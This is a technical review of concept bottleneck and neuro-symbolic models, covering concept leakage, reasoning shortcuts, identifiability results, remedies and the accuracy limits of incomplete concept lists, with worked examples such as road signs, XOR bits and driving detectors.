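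*Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (Parisini, Chakraborti et al., 2025) distinguishes two forms of leakage. In concept-task leakage, a score is more informative about the label than the true concept is (I(ĉᵢ; y) > I(cᵢ; y)). In inter-concept leakage, two scores are more informative about each other than the two true concepts are (I(ĉᵢ; ĉⱼ) > I(cᵢ; cⱼ)). A "red border" score that was slightly higher on triangular signs than on round ones would be an example of inter-concept leakage.

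The leak in the four-sign model would mislead anyone who used it. A score of 0.6 looks like doubt about the sign's shape, but it encodes "yield". If an engineer intervenes by correcting the 0.6 to 1, an f that picks the nearest level will wrongly change its answer from "yield" to "roadworks". Replacing every score with the true value would cut the model's accuracy from 100 to 50 per cent.

### Why training produces leakage

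Joint training minimises the label loss plus λ times the concept loss. The usual loss, cross-entropy, is −ln p when the model gives probability p to the correct answer. A clean detector, with scores very close to 0 and 1, has almost no concept loss, but f can do no better than chance between two signs, so its label loss is ln 2, about 0.69. The four-level detector has an average concept loss of about 0.31 and, if f separates the levels cleanly, almost no label loss. Leaking therefore gives the lower total when 0.31λ is less than 0.69, which is true for any λ below about 2.2.

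A larger λ doesn't remove the incentive to leak, because the model can move its scores closer to 0 and 1. With scores of 0.01, 0.1, 0.9 and 0.99, the average concept loss is 0.058, and leaking still lowers the total loss as long as λ is below about 12.

The incentive exists because the concept list is incomplete. If it also included "has a pictogram", which is true of only the roadworks and keep-right signs, f could identify every sign from the true concepts and the extra levels would be useless. Parisini and colleagues give a medical example. A model recommends cancer treatment using concepts that pathologists read from a biopsy, such as tumour grade. The right treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread, which is not on the list, so training can encode that information in the grade. A doctor who then corrects the grade also changes the information about spread that the model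 uses.

Parisini and colleagues tested several causes of leakage. They removed concepts from five datasets and trained models at three values of λ, and leakage was higher than with the full list in 14 of 15 comparisons. It was also higher in seven of nine comparisons where f was linear but the true rule was not, because the detector had to compute some of what f could not. Raising λ reduced leakage, but never to zero, and above about 10 it sometimes made the model fail at its task or leak more. Concept scores expressed as logits leaked more than those expressed as probabilities.

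Sequential training doesn't solve the problem, because the detector's scores still vary from image to image and f can learn to use any variation that improves its predictions.

### From suspicious accuracy to bits

Mahinpei and colleagues described the problem in 2021. Early work found that models could reach high accuracy even with concepts that were irrelevant to the task, according to *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (Kalampalikis, Gupta and colleagues, 2025). In 2022, Havasi and colleagues presented models that use hard scores and predict each concept partly from the others. Accuracy is still the simplest sign of leakage. Kalampalikis and colleagues define leakage as the amount by which a model's accuracy exceeds that of the best possible predictor given the true concepts. For the four signs, leakage is 50 percentage points.

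That definition requires knowing how well the best possible predictor would perform, and it can't show which concept is leaking. Parisini and colleagues instead estimate the two mutual informations for each concept, divide their difference by H(y), and set negative results to zero. The four-sign detector would score (2 − 1)/2 = 0.5.

The researchers compared pairs of models with nearly identical test results to show that ordinary tests miss leakage. Two models of coloured 3D shapes both had perfect concept and label accuracy, but one had been trained with λ at 0.1 and the other at 0.01. When the researchers replaced every score with the true concept value, the first model did as well as a predictor trained on true concepts, while the second did 67 percentage points worse. In two other pairs, the leakier model fell short by 30 and 14 points. The new measure identified the leakier model in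 all three pairs.

Across eight versions of their datasets, concept-task leakage correlated with this shortfall at between 0.49 and 0.84. Inter-concept leakage usually correlated less strongly.

Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, use a slightly different quantity, I(y; ĉ | c), the information the scores add about the label once the true concepts are known. They estimate it by training one classifier on the true concepts and another on the true concepts plus the scores, then comparing how well the two predict the label. On artificial data with 30 preset levels of leakage, the estimates followed the true level in nearly all configurations. How closely they followed it depended on the type of classifier, and a few estimates were negative, though the true quantity can't be. A weak classifier will also miss information that a stronger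 one could use, so a low estimate doesn't prove that a model is free of leakage.

In *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025) argue that leakage is built into the method. The loss trains each score to encode its concept but does not penalise it for encoding anything else. In principle, a score could encode the entire image and still satisfy the concept loss.

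One test for extra information in a bottleneck's concept scores leaves some known properties off the concept list and measures how much the scores reveal about them. In the MPI3D dataset, which shows objects on a robot arm, the task is to name the object's shape. Beyond what the concepts explained, the bottleneck's scores removed 28 per cent of the uncertainty about the arm's horizontal position, compared with 35 per cent for an ordinary network. They also removed 7 per cent of the uncertainty about its vertical position, which has no bearing on the task. On a standard set of everyday photographs, the bottleneck carried almost as much extra information as the ordinary network, at 18.5 against 19.8 per cent.

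### Robots, Sudoku and a test of the definition

Real datasets rarely come with a known rule linking concepts to labels. For *Measuring What Matters*, Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues (2026) therefore built two artificial benchmarks with known rules. In the first, a model sorts small pictures of cartoon robots into two made-up types, Glorps and Drents. The rule adds up points for body parts. Pointy feet count most towards Glorp, a round head and a closed mouth count somewhat less, and knees count against. A model given every feature would be right 99 per cent of the time, and an ordinary network reached 88 per cent.

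With the seven correct concepts, a plain bottleneck's accuracy was 84.5 per cent, rising to 92.0 per cent when a perfect expert corrected its concepts. The researchers then imitated annotators who had seen only six of the ten kinds of foot and listed each as a separate concept. Accuracy dropped to 77.6 per cent, or 85.7 per cent after corrections. Four in ten test robots had a kind of foot that was not on the list, so f's input did not indicate whether their feet were pointy, even after perfect corrections.

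The gain from corrections also depended on which concepts the corrector got right. A simulated expert and a language model were each right about 80 per cent of the time, but the expert achieved 42 per cent of the gain from perfect corrections and the language model only 11 per cent. The language model did no better than chance on knees, the concept that most often needed correcting.

Skirzyński and colleagues measured leakage in four designs trained on the incomplete list. In a more direct test, they rounded a model's concept scores to yes or no, with a cutoff of 0.5. Rounding doesn't change which concepts the model marks as present, so a model that relied only on the concepts would perform just as well.

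| Model | Concept-task leakage | Inter-concept leakage | Change in accuracy when given its own yes-or-no answers (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain bottleneck | 0.0523 | 0.0124 | 0.0 |
| Concept embedding model | 0.0982 | 0.0240 | −18.0 |
| Probabilistic bottleneck | 0.1084 | 0.0414 | −17.7 |
| Energy-based model | 0.0017 | 0.0000 | −6.0 |

The leakage figures come from a single training run, and the last column covers only the robots whose concepts the procedure selected for correction.

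The energy-based model has almost no leakage by this definition. It learns how well images, concepts and labels fit together, and it predicts the label directly from the image until someone corrects a concept. Its concept scores carry hardly any extra information because the decision doesn't go through them. An engineer who relied on the leakage measure would approve a model that has no working bottleneck.

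The plain bottleneck shows the opposite problem. Its scores leak, but it lost nothing in the direct test because its final predictor was trained on true yes-or-no labels and so never learned to use the extra information. Mutual information describes what a score contains, but a verifier also needs to know what the decision depends on. The second premise therefore requires checking both that the scores are clean and that the output depends on the input only through them.

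The direct test is a useful second check and needs no concept labels. Its results are harder to interpret for the embedding and probabilistic models, because an intervention swaps in a different vector for "present" or "absent", and some of the lost accuracy may come from a poor replacement vector.

Leakage was most harmful when software had chosen or labelled the concepts. With labels from CLIP, the plain design's accuracy fell from 71.9 to 53.6 per cent when the researchers corrected every concept. Replacing the concept scores with the model's own yes-or-no answers lowered accuracy nearly as much, so most of the loss came from removing the hidden information. On photographs of 25 bird species, a model with automatically labelled concepts also fell from 84.8 to 44.5 per cent after full correction, while one trained on human labels rose from 39.6 to 70.6. Choosing between these two models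 only on their accuracy before correction would have favoured the one whose concepts meant less.

Leaked information can also be unreliable on unfamiliar inputs. The concept embedding model's vectors recorded whether an unlisted kind of foot was pointy, and a classifier trained on robots with such feet could detect this with 99 per cent accuracy. But a classifier trained on the familiar feet was only 30 to 90 per cent accurate on the unlisted kind, depending on the training run, because the code that f had learned for the familiar feet did not apply to them.

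The second benchmark has a complete concept list. A model decides from an image whether a filled-in Sudoku board is valid, using 27 concepts, one for each row, column and block. The board is valid only if all 27 are satisfied. Models could decline to answer, but had to aim for 99 per cent accuracy on the boards they answered. The plain bottleneck answered 79.8 per cent of boards and an ordinary network 2.6 per cent. At a lower image resolution, where more than half of the boards had at least one wrongly predicted concept, the bottleneck still answered 58.8 per cent.

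Because the rule is known, engineers can also write it into f instead of training f, which prevents f from learning to exploit a leak. When the researchers flipped 30 per cent of the training labels, a bottleneck with a written rule was unaffected, while one with a learned f lost about 5 points and the ordinary network lost about 20.

### What the remedies cost

Hard scores are the simplest remedy. Parisini and colleagues treat a model with hard scores and independent training as free of leakage by construction, but Mahinpei and colleagues found that hard scores can leak too, though less. The disagreement is partly about how to define leakage. A hard score can leak only through its mistakes. Suppose a detector always answers "not triangular" for yield signs, so it answers "triangular" only for roadworks signs. The score carries 0.81 bits about the label, less than the true concept's 1 bit,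 so Parisini and colleagues would count no leakage. The conditional measure of Makonnen and colleagues gives 0.5 bits of leakage, because the mistake separates yield signs from roadworks signs.

For verification, it helps a great deal that hard scores leak only through mistakes, since mistakes are what a concept test counts. If a hard detector has an error rate of p, its score can carry at most

−p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

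bits beyond its concept. For an error rate of 1 per cent, roughly what 300 clean tests support, that is about 0.08 bits. The amounts can add up, though. Forty-three such detectors could together carry up to 3.5 extra bits, and identifying one of 43 equally common signs takes 5.4. Soft scores have no comparable limit, however well they do on the concept test.

Models with hard scores lose any accuracy that depended on the leak. On the robot-arm pictures, an ordinary bottleneck classified the object's shape with 99.9 per cent accuracy and two designs with hard scores reached 24.2 per cent, although all three had perfect concept accuracy.

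Independent training keeps f from learning a hidden code, but the scores may still contain one. If f receives soft scores when the model is in use, scores of 0.6 and 0.9 can lead to different answers for two equally triangular signs. Combining independent training with hard scores prevents this. Sequential training can help f compensate for a detector's usual mistakes, but independent training and hard scores do not.

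Almudévar and colleagues instead add a penalty to the loss. For a yes-or-no concept, the penalty pulls every score towards one fixed value if the concept is present and another if it is absent, so two triangular signs should end up with the same score. On the robot-arm pictures, as they strengthened the penalty, the information about horizontal position fell from 28.1 per cent to 10.7, 6.7 and 0, and label accuracy fell from 99.9 per cent to 92.7, 46.0 and 24.9. On bird photographs, the strongest penalty lowered label accuracy by about four points and concept accuracy by half a point.

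The penalty is less effective on complicated images. For the everyday photographs, even the strongest version reduced the leaked information only from 18.5 to 17.6 per cent. The measure also counts only information about the properties left off the list, not information about the label. On another set of simple shapes, the weakest penalty reduced measured leakage to 2.5 per cent while label accuracy stayed at 100 per cent. Stronger penalties then cut accuracy to about 30 per cent, so the model with 2.5 per cent measured leakage had still been getting most of its answers from something other than its concepts.

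Kalampalikis and colleagues instead have an engineer specify which concepts may influence which classes, and the network has no other paths between them. This prevents f from using irrelevant concepts, but it wouldn't help with the four signs, where "triangular" is relevant to every class.

All these remedies show how much accuracy the named concepts can support. Parisini and colleagues recommend measuring this before building a detector, by training several classifiers, from simple to complex, on the true concept labels. If even the complex ones do badly, the list needs more concepts, and if nobody can supply them, the task is a poor fit for this kind of model.

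### The case for leaving some leakage in

Espinosa Zarlenga (2026) argues in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* that this advice would rule out most real tasks. Concept lists are nearly always incomplete because labels are expensive and nobody knows in advance everything a task will require. With an incomplete list, a model without leakage is bound to be inaccurate, and people will not use it.

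He proposes to control leakage instead of removing it. Each concept's representation should split into a part that an intervention changes, c̄ᵢ, and a remainder, rᵢ. Leakage is benign if two conditions hold. The remainders taken together, r, must supply what the concepts miss:

I(y; r | c) ≈ I(y; x | c).

And the part that an intervention changes must contribute what its concept contributes:

I(y; c̄ᵢ | rᵢ, ĉ₋ᵢ) ≈ I(y; cᵢ | c₋ᵢ),

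where −i means all concepts except the i-th. To encourage this, he adds a term to the training loss, which is the label loss after replacing all the concept scores with their true values. The model then has to make good use of corrected concepts, and the remainder is left to carry what they lack.

His main experiment uses bird photographs with only 22 of the usual 112 concepts. It compares a leaky model, which has those 22 concepts plus 500 unnamed values that can encode any information, with an independently trained bottleneck. The leaky model was right 73.3 per cent of the time and the bottleneck 47.6 per cent. They detected the concepts about equally well, and the leaky model also did better under interventions. For each species, he compared the five inputs with the largest weights in each model, and on average 4.3 of the five were the same. Two bottlenecks trained from different random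 starts shared 4.5.

This is good evidence against the claim that leakage always ruins interventions. Espinosa Zarlenga also has a point that critics call leaky models "less interpretable" without giving a testable definition of the term. His model looks like the better choice for a doctor who wants an accurate suggestion and a way to correct it.

A verifier can supply the definition he asks for by counting how many of the inputs to f have a specification. In the leaky model, 22 out of 522 do, and component tests on those 22 concepts would give no information about the other 500 inputs. Comparing weights doesn't settle how much those 500 matter, since 500 small contributions can outweigh five large ones, and the 26-point advantage in accuracy suggests that they often do.

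He concedes that the concepts only partly explain such a model's decisions. He also accepts that leakage may encourage shortcuts and make interventions fail when conditions change. He does not try to rebut either concern, and replies that shortcuts are a problem for neural networks in general. That is true, but engineers turned to named concepts hoping to avoid that problem.

He also argues that when the concept list is incomplete, the concepts can't fully explain a model's predictions, even without leakage. They can't explain why the correct answer is correct, but they still fully determine the model's answer. With 22 hard scores, f has about 4.2 million possible inputs, and a computer can list the model's answers to all of them, including the wrong ones.

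## Right answers from wrong concepts

The third premise is that the learned concepts are the intended ones. When developers train detectors on concept labels, the labels at least tie each score to its name. In many designs without concept labels, the developer writes the rule that links concepts to answers, fixes it as the final predictor f, and trains the detector g only on final-answer labels. Researchers call these models neuro-symbolic because they join a neural network to symbolic logic. Skipping concept labels saves a lot of work, and developers hope that a detector can satisfy the rule on thousands of examples only by learning the right concepts.

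### Two detectors that are always wrong

Suppose a model takes images of two handwritten bits, a and b, as input, and the label is a XOR b, which is 1 if the bits differ and 0 if they match. A separate detector reads each bit, and a function f computes the XOR of the two readings. Now suppose both detectors always output the wrong bit.

| True bits | Reported bits | Correct label | Model's label |
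|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 1, 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 1, 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 0, 0 | 0 | 0 |

Every label is right even though every concept is wrong. More data can't help, because the table already covers every case. Leakage measures wouldn't detect the error either, since an inverted bit carries the same information as the true one.

The training loss shows why nothing corrects the error. The model's probability for a label y is the total probability that g gives to all the concept lists c that lead to y:

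p(y | x) = Σ p(c | x), summed over every c with f(c) = y.

For the label 1, the lists (0, 1) and (1, 0) count equally, so training rewards the detector for putting its probability on either.

### Pedestrians and red lights

In *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI*, Marconato, Morettin and colleagues (2026) give the example of a car that must stop if there is a pedestrian or a red light. If its "pedestrian" detector responds to red lights and its "red light" detector responds to pedestrians, the car still stops whenever it should.

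The harm appears when someone reuses the detectors under a different rule. For example, an ambulance on an emergency call may pass a red light but must stop for pedestrians.

| Scene | Detectors report | Car, ordinary rule | Ambulance should | Ambulance does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian only | Red light only | Stops, correctly | Stop | Go |
| Red light only | Pedestrian only | Stops, correctly | Go | Stop |
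| Both | Both | Stops, correctly | Stop | Stop |
| Neither | Neither | Goes, correctly | Go | Go |

Marconato and colleagues concede that shortcuts do no harm if the only goal is accurate answers that obey the rule. A car that only ever follows the ordinary rule drives equally well with its pedestrian and red-light detectors swapped. But a verifier who proved that this car always stops when its "pedestrian" score is high would have proved something about red lights instead of pedestrians. The car's explanations would also be wrong, because it would give a red light as the reason for stopping when a person was crossing.

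### Counting the possible shortcuts

To define a reasoning shortcut formally, let α(c) be the concept list that the detector reports when the true list is c. A correct detector has α(c) = c for every c. A reasoning shortcut is any other α for which

f(α(c)) = f(c) for every c that occurs in the training data.

To count the shortcuts, one goes through every possible α, keeps those that pass this test, and subtracts one for the correct α.

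Two bits give four concept lists, and α can map each to any of the four, so there are 4⁴ = 256 possible maps. To keep the label right, α must map each list to one of the two lists that share its label. That leaves 2⁴ = 16 maps, of which 15 are shortcuts. If each detector sees only its own bit, the inverted pair is the only shortcut left.

In general, M concept lists with the same label contribute a factor of M^M. In the driving example, three of the four lists have the label "stop", which gives 3³ − 1 = 26 shortcuts. If we add a third concept, "green light", and let the car go only on green with no pedestrian and no red light, seven of the eight lists have the label "stop", which gives 7⁷ − 1 = 823,542 shortcuts. These counts apply when the detectors receive the whole image and every combination of concepts occurs in training.

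The number of wrong concept assignments that still give right answers depends on the rule, the training data, the training objective and the kinds of detector the network can learn. A developer can reduce it by changing any of these. Suppose a model learns to read digits from their sums, and its only examples are 4 + 5 = 9 and 3 + 2 = 5. A detector that reads 2 as 4, 3 as 1, 4 as 3 and 5 as 6 gets both sums right. If the developer adds 5 + 5 = 10 and 5 + 3 = 8, only the correct readings fit all four sums. The first new sum determines 5, which then determines 4 and 3, and 3 determines 2.

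A second task with the same concepts can also help, but it has to rule out the wrong readings that the first task allows. Training on the product as well as the sum doesn't quite do this for the first two examples, although Marconato and colleagues, who suggest it, say it leaves only the correct reading. A detector that reads every 4 as 5 and every 5 as 4 still gets a sum of 9 and a product of 20.

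### When the model learns the rule too

An ordinary concept bottleneck model learns f as well, which leaves more room for error. In *Shortcuts and Identifiability in Concept-Based Models from a Neuro-Symbolic Lens*, Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues (2025) call the resulting failures joint reasoning shortcuts. In their main example, the model sees two handwritten digits and must say whether their sum is odd. The training data has no pairs in which an even digit is followed by an odd one. A model can then reduce each digit to 0 for even or 1 for odd and subtract the second from the first. This works for every training pair, but an even digit followed by an odd one gives −1 instead of 1.

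They count 64 shortcuts in this task with digits from 0 to 4 if the developer supplies the rule, and about 100,000 if the model learns the rule.

Bortolotti and colleagues also prove when such failures are impossible. Their theorem has four conditions:

1. Each input determines its true concepts without ambiguity.
2. The true concepts determine the label.
3. f gains nothing from hedging. If two concept lists lead to different labels, splitting the probability between them never makes f more confident than the better of the two would.
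4. There are no deterministic joint shortcuts, meaning ones in which the same true concepts always produce the same report.

Any model that meets these conditions and fits the label distribution perfectly has the intended concepts and the intended rule. The theorem reduces an infinite set of possible failures, including detectors that mix several shortcuts at random, to a finite count. But the conditions are hard to meet. A sign half covered by snow can violate the first, and an incomplete concept list violates the second.

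Even when the theorem applies, it doesn't guarantee that the concepts have the right names. Bortolotti and colleagues count a model as correct if its concepts match the true ones after reordering or after a reversible change such as negation, provided that f undoes the change. By that standard, both the inverted bits and the swapped driving detectors are correct, since XOR gives the same answer when the bits are inverted and "or" gives the same answer when the detectors are swapped. This standard is reasonable for a model whose concepts have no names yet. But a safety engineer needs the names to be right, so some labelled examples are still necessary.

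### What trained models learn

Bortolotti and colleagues trained several models without concept labels. The table gives F1 scores, which range from 0 to 1, for a model that was given the rule and for a bottleneck that learned its own. The last column shows how well the learned f performed when given the true concepts.

| Task | Model | Labels | Concepts | Learned rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of two digits | Rule supplied | 0.98 | 0.99 | – |
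| Sum of two digits | Bottleneck | 0.98 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Is the sum odd? | Rule supplied | 0.99 | 0.43 | – |
| Is the sum odd? | Bottleneck | 0.90 | 0.09 | 0.54 |
| Scenes of simple 3D objects | Rule supplied | 0.99 | 0.25 | – |
| Scenes of simple 3D objects | Bottleneck | 0.99 | 0.19 | 0.01 |

The first task provably has no shortcuts, and both models learned the right concepts. On the other two tasks, the models still got most labels right but learned poor concepts, even with the correct rule built in. The researchers matched learned concepts to true ones by correlation before scoring them, so a simple change of names can't explain the low scores. Two models that learned the rule for odd sums merged the digits so much that they used only about two of the ten available values.

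They then tested the bottleneck on the pairs missing from its training data, which had an even digit first and an odd digit second. Its label score was 0.01. Training f on true concepts and labels left the score at 0.01, while training the detector on full concept labels raised it to 0.40. Doing both raised it to 0.97. So concept labels alone don't guarantee the right rule. If engineers know the rule, writing it into f removes that part of the problem.

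Three easier remedies failed to improve the concepts or the rule on the odd-sum task, even in combination. One makes the model redraw the input from its concepts, and another pushes it to use all concept values equally often. The third, contrastive learning, trains it to give altered copies of an image the same concepts and different images different ones. This did stop the model from merging digits. According to the survey by Marconato and colleagues, none of the remedies tried on a standard set of real driving images, including concept labels, has removed every shortcut.

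Whether a model learns the right concepts can also vary from one training run to the next. *Accelerating NeurASP with vectorization and caching* (2026) describes a task in which a model sees playing cards and learns only from the sum of their values. A card's value is its rank times a number for its suit, so the three of clubs (3 × 2) and the two of spades (2 × 3) are both worth 6. Five training runs ended with the same accuracy on the sums but very different accuracies on the cards.

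Disagreement between runs is therefore a warning sign that can be detected without concept labels. As with the interchangeable bird detectors, though, runs that agree may all have learned the same shortcut.

Neural module networks have had the same problem. They answer a question by chaining small networks with named tasks, such as finding the dogs in a picture and then keeping the black ones. In 2020, Subramanian and colleagues found that modules trained only on final answers often did not perform the tasks they were named for. Training the modules on their intermediate outputs and restricting their design made them much more faithful, with little loss of accuracy.

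### Shortcuts as a constraint problem

Engineers would like to know before training whether a task allows shortcuts. *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (Takemura, Inoue and Nishino, 2026) treats the question as a puzzle whose unknowns are the meanings of the network's outputs. In its first example, four outputs must stand for the digits 0, 1, 2 and 3, each used once. The first and fourth must add up to 3, as must the second and third. Only one of the eight assignments that satisfy these constraints is intended.

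They trace many shortcuts to symmetry. If a reshuffling of the concept values turns every valid assignment into another valid one, the constraints can't single out the intended assignment. The simplest reshuffling swaps two values, so a task without shortcuts must rule out all such swaps, but ruling them out isn't enough. Suppose three outputs stand for 0, 1 and 2, and each must be one more than the output before it, counting 0 as the number after 2. Swapping any two values breaks this rule, but (0, 1, 2), (1, 2, 0) and (2, 0, 1) are all valid.

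Their checking algorithm therefore searches for alternatives directly. It confirms that the intended assignment satisfies the constraints, excludes that assignment, and runs a logic solver to look for another. If the solver finds none, the intended assignment is the only one that satisfies the constraints. In the worst case, this check is as hard as proving that a logical formula has no solution (coNP-complete), and no known method for that is always fast. Counting the alternatives is harder still (#P-complete). On eight benchmarks, though, each search took about half a second or less, with the solver stopping after 10,000 alternatives.

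Two of the eight benchmarks had no shortcuts when every concept was assumed to be used exactly once. Without that assumption, all eight had shortcuts. Ordinary training doesn't enforce the assumption, and Bortolotti and colleagues found merged concepts in their trained models, so a certificate that depends on it would miss those failures.

When the solver finds a shortcut, a repair procedure fixes the meaning of one output and searches again. In the example with four digits, fixing the second output as 1 leaves two valid assignments, and fixing the first as 0 leaves one. On one driving benchmark the procedure had to fix all 21 outputs, which amounts to specifying every concept by hand. Takemura and colleagues report that it failed on a second driving benchmark even after 100 rounds. That number of rounds is hard to reconcile with the published algorithm, which fixes a new output each round,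 because the second benchmark also has only 21 outputs.

Another limit of the symmetry analysis is that it assumes all concepts share one set of values. Xu (2026), in *Reasoning Shortcuts and Value Symmetries*, points out that real benchmarks mix colours, shapes and yes-or-no properties. Forcing these into one set gives misleading results. On a benchmark of 3D objects, symmetry then failed to account for 91 per cent of the pairs of valid assignments. That figure dropped to zero when Xu allowed each concept's values to be reshuffled separately. With the single set, which shapes counted as interchangeable also depended on the order in which Xu listed them.

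Xu also compared the theory with trained models, using ten training runs on each of several digit-arithmetic tasks. In 94 cases a model misread the digits but still gave the right answer. The product was zero in all of them, because when one digit is 0, the other doesn't affect the result. When Xu changed the rule so that 7 behaved like zero, all the errors occurred with 7 instead. Shortcuts were also possible for twelve other target values, but none occurred. So the number of possible shortcuts is a poor guide to how many a model will learn.

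### How many labels expose a shortcut

Testing the concepts against labels would quickly expose these shortcuts. For the inverted bits, one labelled image is enough. The swapped driving detectors take slightly more, because the swap doesn't change their outputs on a scene with both a pedestrian and a red light, or with neither. If half the test scenes contain exactly one of the two, five random scenes have a 97 per cent chance of including at least one that reveals the swap.

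For rarer errors, the rule of three gives the sample size. About 300 random labelled images are enough to catch, with 95 per cent confidence, a shortcut that makes a detector wrong on 1 per cent of images. Checking 21 concepts this way takes at most 6,300 labels.

The reply is largely right. Someone who checks only final answers will miss shortcuts, but the component tests in the first premise would catch the common ones. Developers can still save most of the labelling effort, since labelling a few thousand test examples takes much less work than labelling a whole training set.

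Catching every shortcut requires, in the worst case, labelling every combination of concepts. Marconato and colleagues note that a flexible enough detector can be right on all the labelled combinations and wrong on the rest. Xu found that one of the 21 driving concepts follows from four of the others, which leaves 20 free concepts and 2²⁰ combinations, or just over a million.

Fixing a shortcut can also take more work than finding it. Developers can fix swapped or inverted concepts by renaming the detectors' outputs, but renaming can't separate two concepts that the model has merged, so in that case they have to retrain it.

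A few labels during training can prevent many of these failures. In *Soft Symbol Grounding for Prototypical Concepts*, Galván-López, Upreti and colleagues (2026) gave their model one labelled image of each digit, plus altered copies, and trained it to classify new images by their similarity to these examples. Its accuracy on the digits was 96 per cent on an addition task and 99 per cent on small Sudoku boards, compared with 27 and 32 per cent for a method that had no labelled examples.

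Handwritten digits are an easy case because most 3s look alike. Pedestrians vary much more, and the survey lists this approach among those that did not remove every shortcut on real driving images. The number of labels needed also depends on the concept. In *Weakly Supervised Concept Learning for Object-centric Visual Reasoning* (2026), a model trained with 1 per cent of the labels recognised an object's size with 88 per cent accuracy but its shape with 71 per cent.

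The choice of images to label matters as well as the number. Pedestrians often cross while the cars have a red light, so a random sample of city traffic may contain few scenes with only a crossing pedestrian or only a red light. A test for swapped detectors needs to include such scenes on purpose.

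## What the bottleneck costs in accuracy and expressiveness

The fourth premise is that the concepts are enough for the task, with a tolerable loss of accuracy and expressiveness. Even if every detector worked perfectly, the model could still give wrong answers, because the list of concepts may leave out something in the image that the decision depends on.

### The ceiling on a leak-free model

With a complete concept set, the input x adds no information about the label y once the concepts c are known, so I(y; x | c) = 0. Espinosa Zarlenga gives the example of a model that can't reliably recognise reptiles if its concept set lacks "scales".

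The true concepts also set a limit on accuracy. Call a model leak-free if its scores ĉ carry no information about the label beyond what the true concepts carry, so I(y; ĉ | c) = 0. Now take all the images that share one list of true concepts. Within this group, the scores give no hint about which image has which label, so the model can do no better than name the group's most common label every time. Averaging over all the groups gives

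accuracy ≤ E_c [ max_y P(y | c) ].

The right-hand side is the accuracy of the best possible predictor given the true concepts. No leak-free bottleneck can exceed it, however good its detectors are. If the concept set is complete, this limit equals the accuracy of the best possible predictor given the whole image.

### Speed limits, short lists and XOR

The simplest way to lose accuracy is to leave out a concept. Speed limit signs for 30 and 50 km/h are both round and white with a red border. Without the number concepts, the two signs have identical concept lists, so if they are equally common, a leak-free model can classify only half of them correctly on average.

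A list of concepts can also be too short. With k yes-or-no concepts, the final predictor f receives at most 2^k different inputs, so with five concepts it can output at most 32 of the 43 road sign classes. If all classes were equally common, accuracy could not exceed 32/43, or about 74 per cent.

In principle, six concepts would be enough, while 200 bird species would need eight and 1,000 classes would need ten. *Partially Shared Concept Bottleneck Models* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses this minimum as the baseline for a score that rewards accuracy and penalises extra concepts. Real lists are much longer because reaching the minimum takes concepts that each split the classes roughly in half, and few properties with everyday names do that.

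Finally, f may be too simple to use the concepts it receives. Suppose the label is a XOR b, which is 1 when exactly one of two concepts is present. A linear f adds up weights, w₁a + w₂b + t, and answers 1 if the total is positive. To get all four cases right, it would need

- t ≤ 0 and w₁ + w₂ + t ≤ 0, for the two cases with label 0;
- w₁ + t > 0 and w₂ + t > 0, for the two cases with label 1.

Adding the first pair gives w₁ + w₂ + 2t ≤ 0, and adding the second gives w₁ + w₂ + 2t > 0, which is a contradiction. A linear rule can therefore get at most three of the four cases right, for instance by answering 1 whenever either concept is present. The concepts are complete here, and a four-row table would solve the task.

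This problem doesn't arise when every class has exactly one list of concepts, as in the road-sign model. A linear f can then give each class one point for every concept that agrees with its list, and only the correct class gets the maximum score.

### Knees and birds

The original experiments by Koh and colleagues included one task where the bottleneck did not reduce accuracy and one where it did. The x-ray column gives the root mean square error on a scale from 0 to 3.

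| Model | Error in arthritis grade | Bird species wrong (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Bottleneck, independent training | 0.435 | 24.0 |
| Bottleneck, sequential training | 0.418 | 24.3 |
| Bottleneck, joint training | 0.418 | 19.9 |
| Ordinary network | 0.441 | 17.5 |
| Ordinary network that also learns to predict the concepts | 0.425 | 16.2 |

On the x-rays, the bottlenecks did at least as well as the ordinary network. Radiologists use the same ten concepts to assign the grade, so the list is nearly complete by definition. The sequential bottleneck needed about a quarter of the training data to match the ordinary network.

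Koh and colleagues explain how a bottleneck can come out ahead using a simplified case in which every relationship is linear. The input has d dimensions, there are k concepts, and the label depends on the input only through the concepts. Let σ_C² be the variance of the noise in the concepts and σ_Y² that of the noise in the label. With plenty of training data, the bottleneck's excess error, meaning its error beyond the unavoidable noise, is at most

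(k/d · σ_Y² + σ_C²) / (σ_Y² + σ_C²)

times that of an ordinary model. With 10 concepts, 1,000 input dimensions, label noise of 1 and concept noise of 0.1, the ratio is 0.1. If the concept noise rises to 10, the ratio is 0.91 and the advantage has almost gone. So a bottleneck helps most when the concepts are few and easy to measure. The calculation assumes a complete list.

On the bird images, every bottleneck model was less accurate than the ordinary network. The jointly trained one came closest, but its λ of 0.01 tied its scores fairly loosely to the concepts. The network in the last row of the table is arguably the fairer comparison, because it was trained with the same concept labels. The bottleneck models were four to eight percentage points less accurate than that network.

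Interventions recovered accuracy on both tasks. On the bird task, Koh and colleagues corrected related concepts together, such as all the wing colours, and had to correct several groups to get a large gain. They call these results optimistic because the simulated expert never makes a mistake and all birds of a species share the same concept values. On the x-ray task, interventions helped less when f was linear than when it was a small neural network, even though the two had been about equally accurate beforehand, and Koh and colleagues could not explain the difference.

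Koh and colleagues also found a case where the bottleneck was clearly more accurate. They pasted each bird species onto its own type of background for training, then shuffled the backgrounds for testing. The ordinary network had an error rate of 62.7 per cent, and the bottlenecks had error rates between 48 and 50 per cent. Several species share each concept, so each concept appears against many backgrounds in training and its detector is less likely to rely on any of them. Koh and colleagues call this a toy experiment and don't expect the advantage to hold for every set of concepts.

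### Is the bird list complete?

Whether the 112 bird concepts are complete depends on the labels used. With the usual species-wide labels, each species has a unique list of concepts, so the true concepts determine the species and the set is complete. The accuracy that bottleneck models lose on the birds then comes from errors in detecting the concepts.

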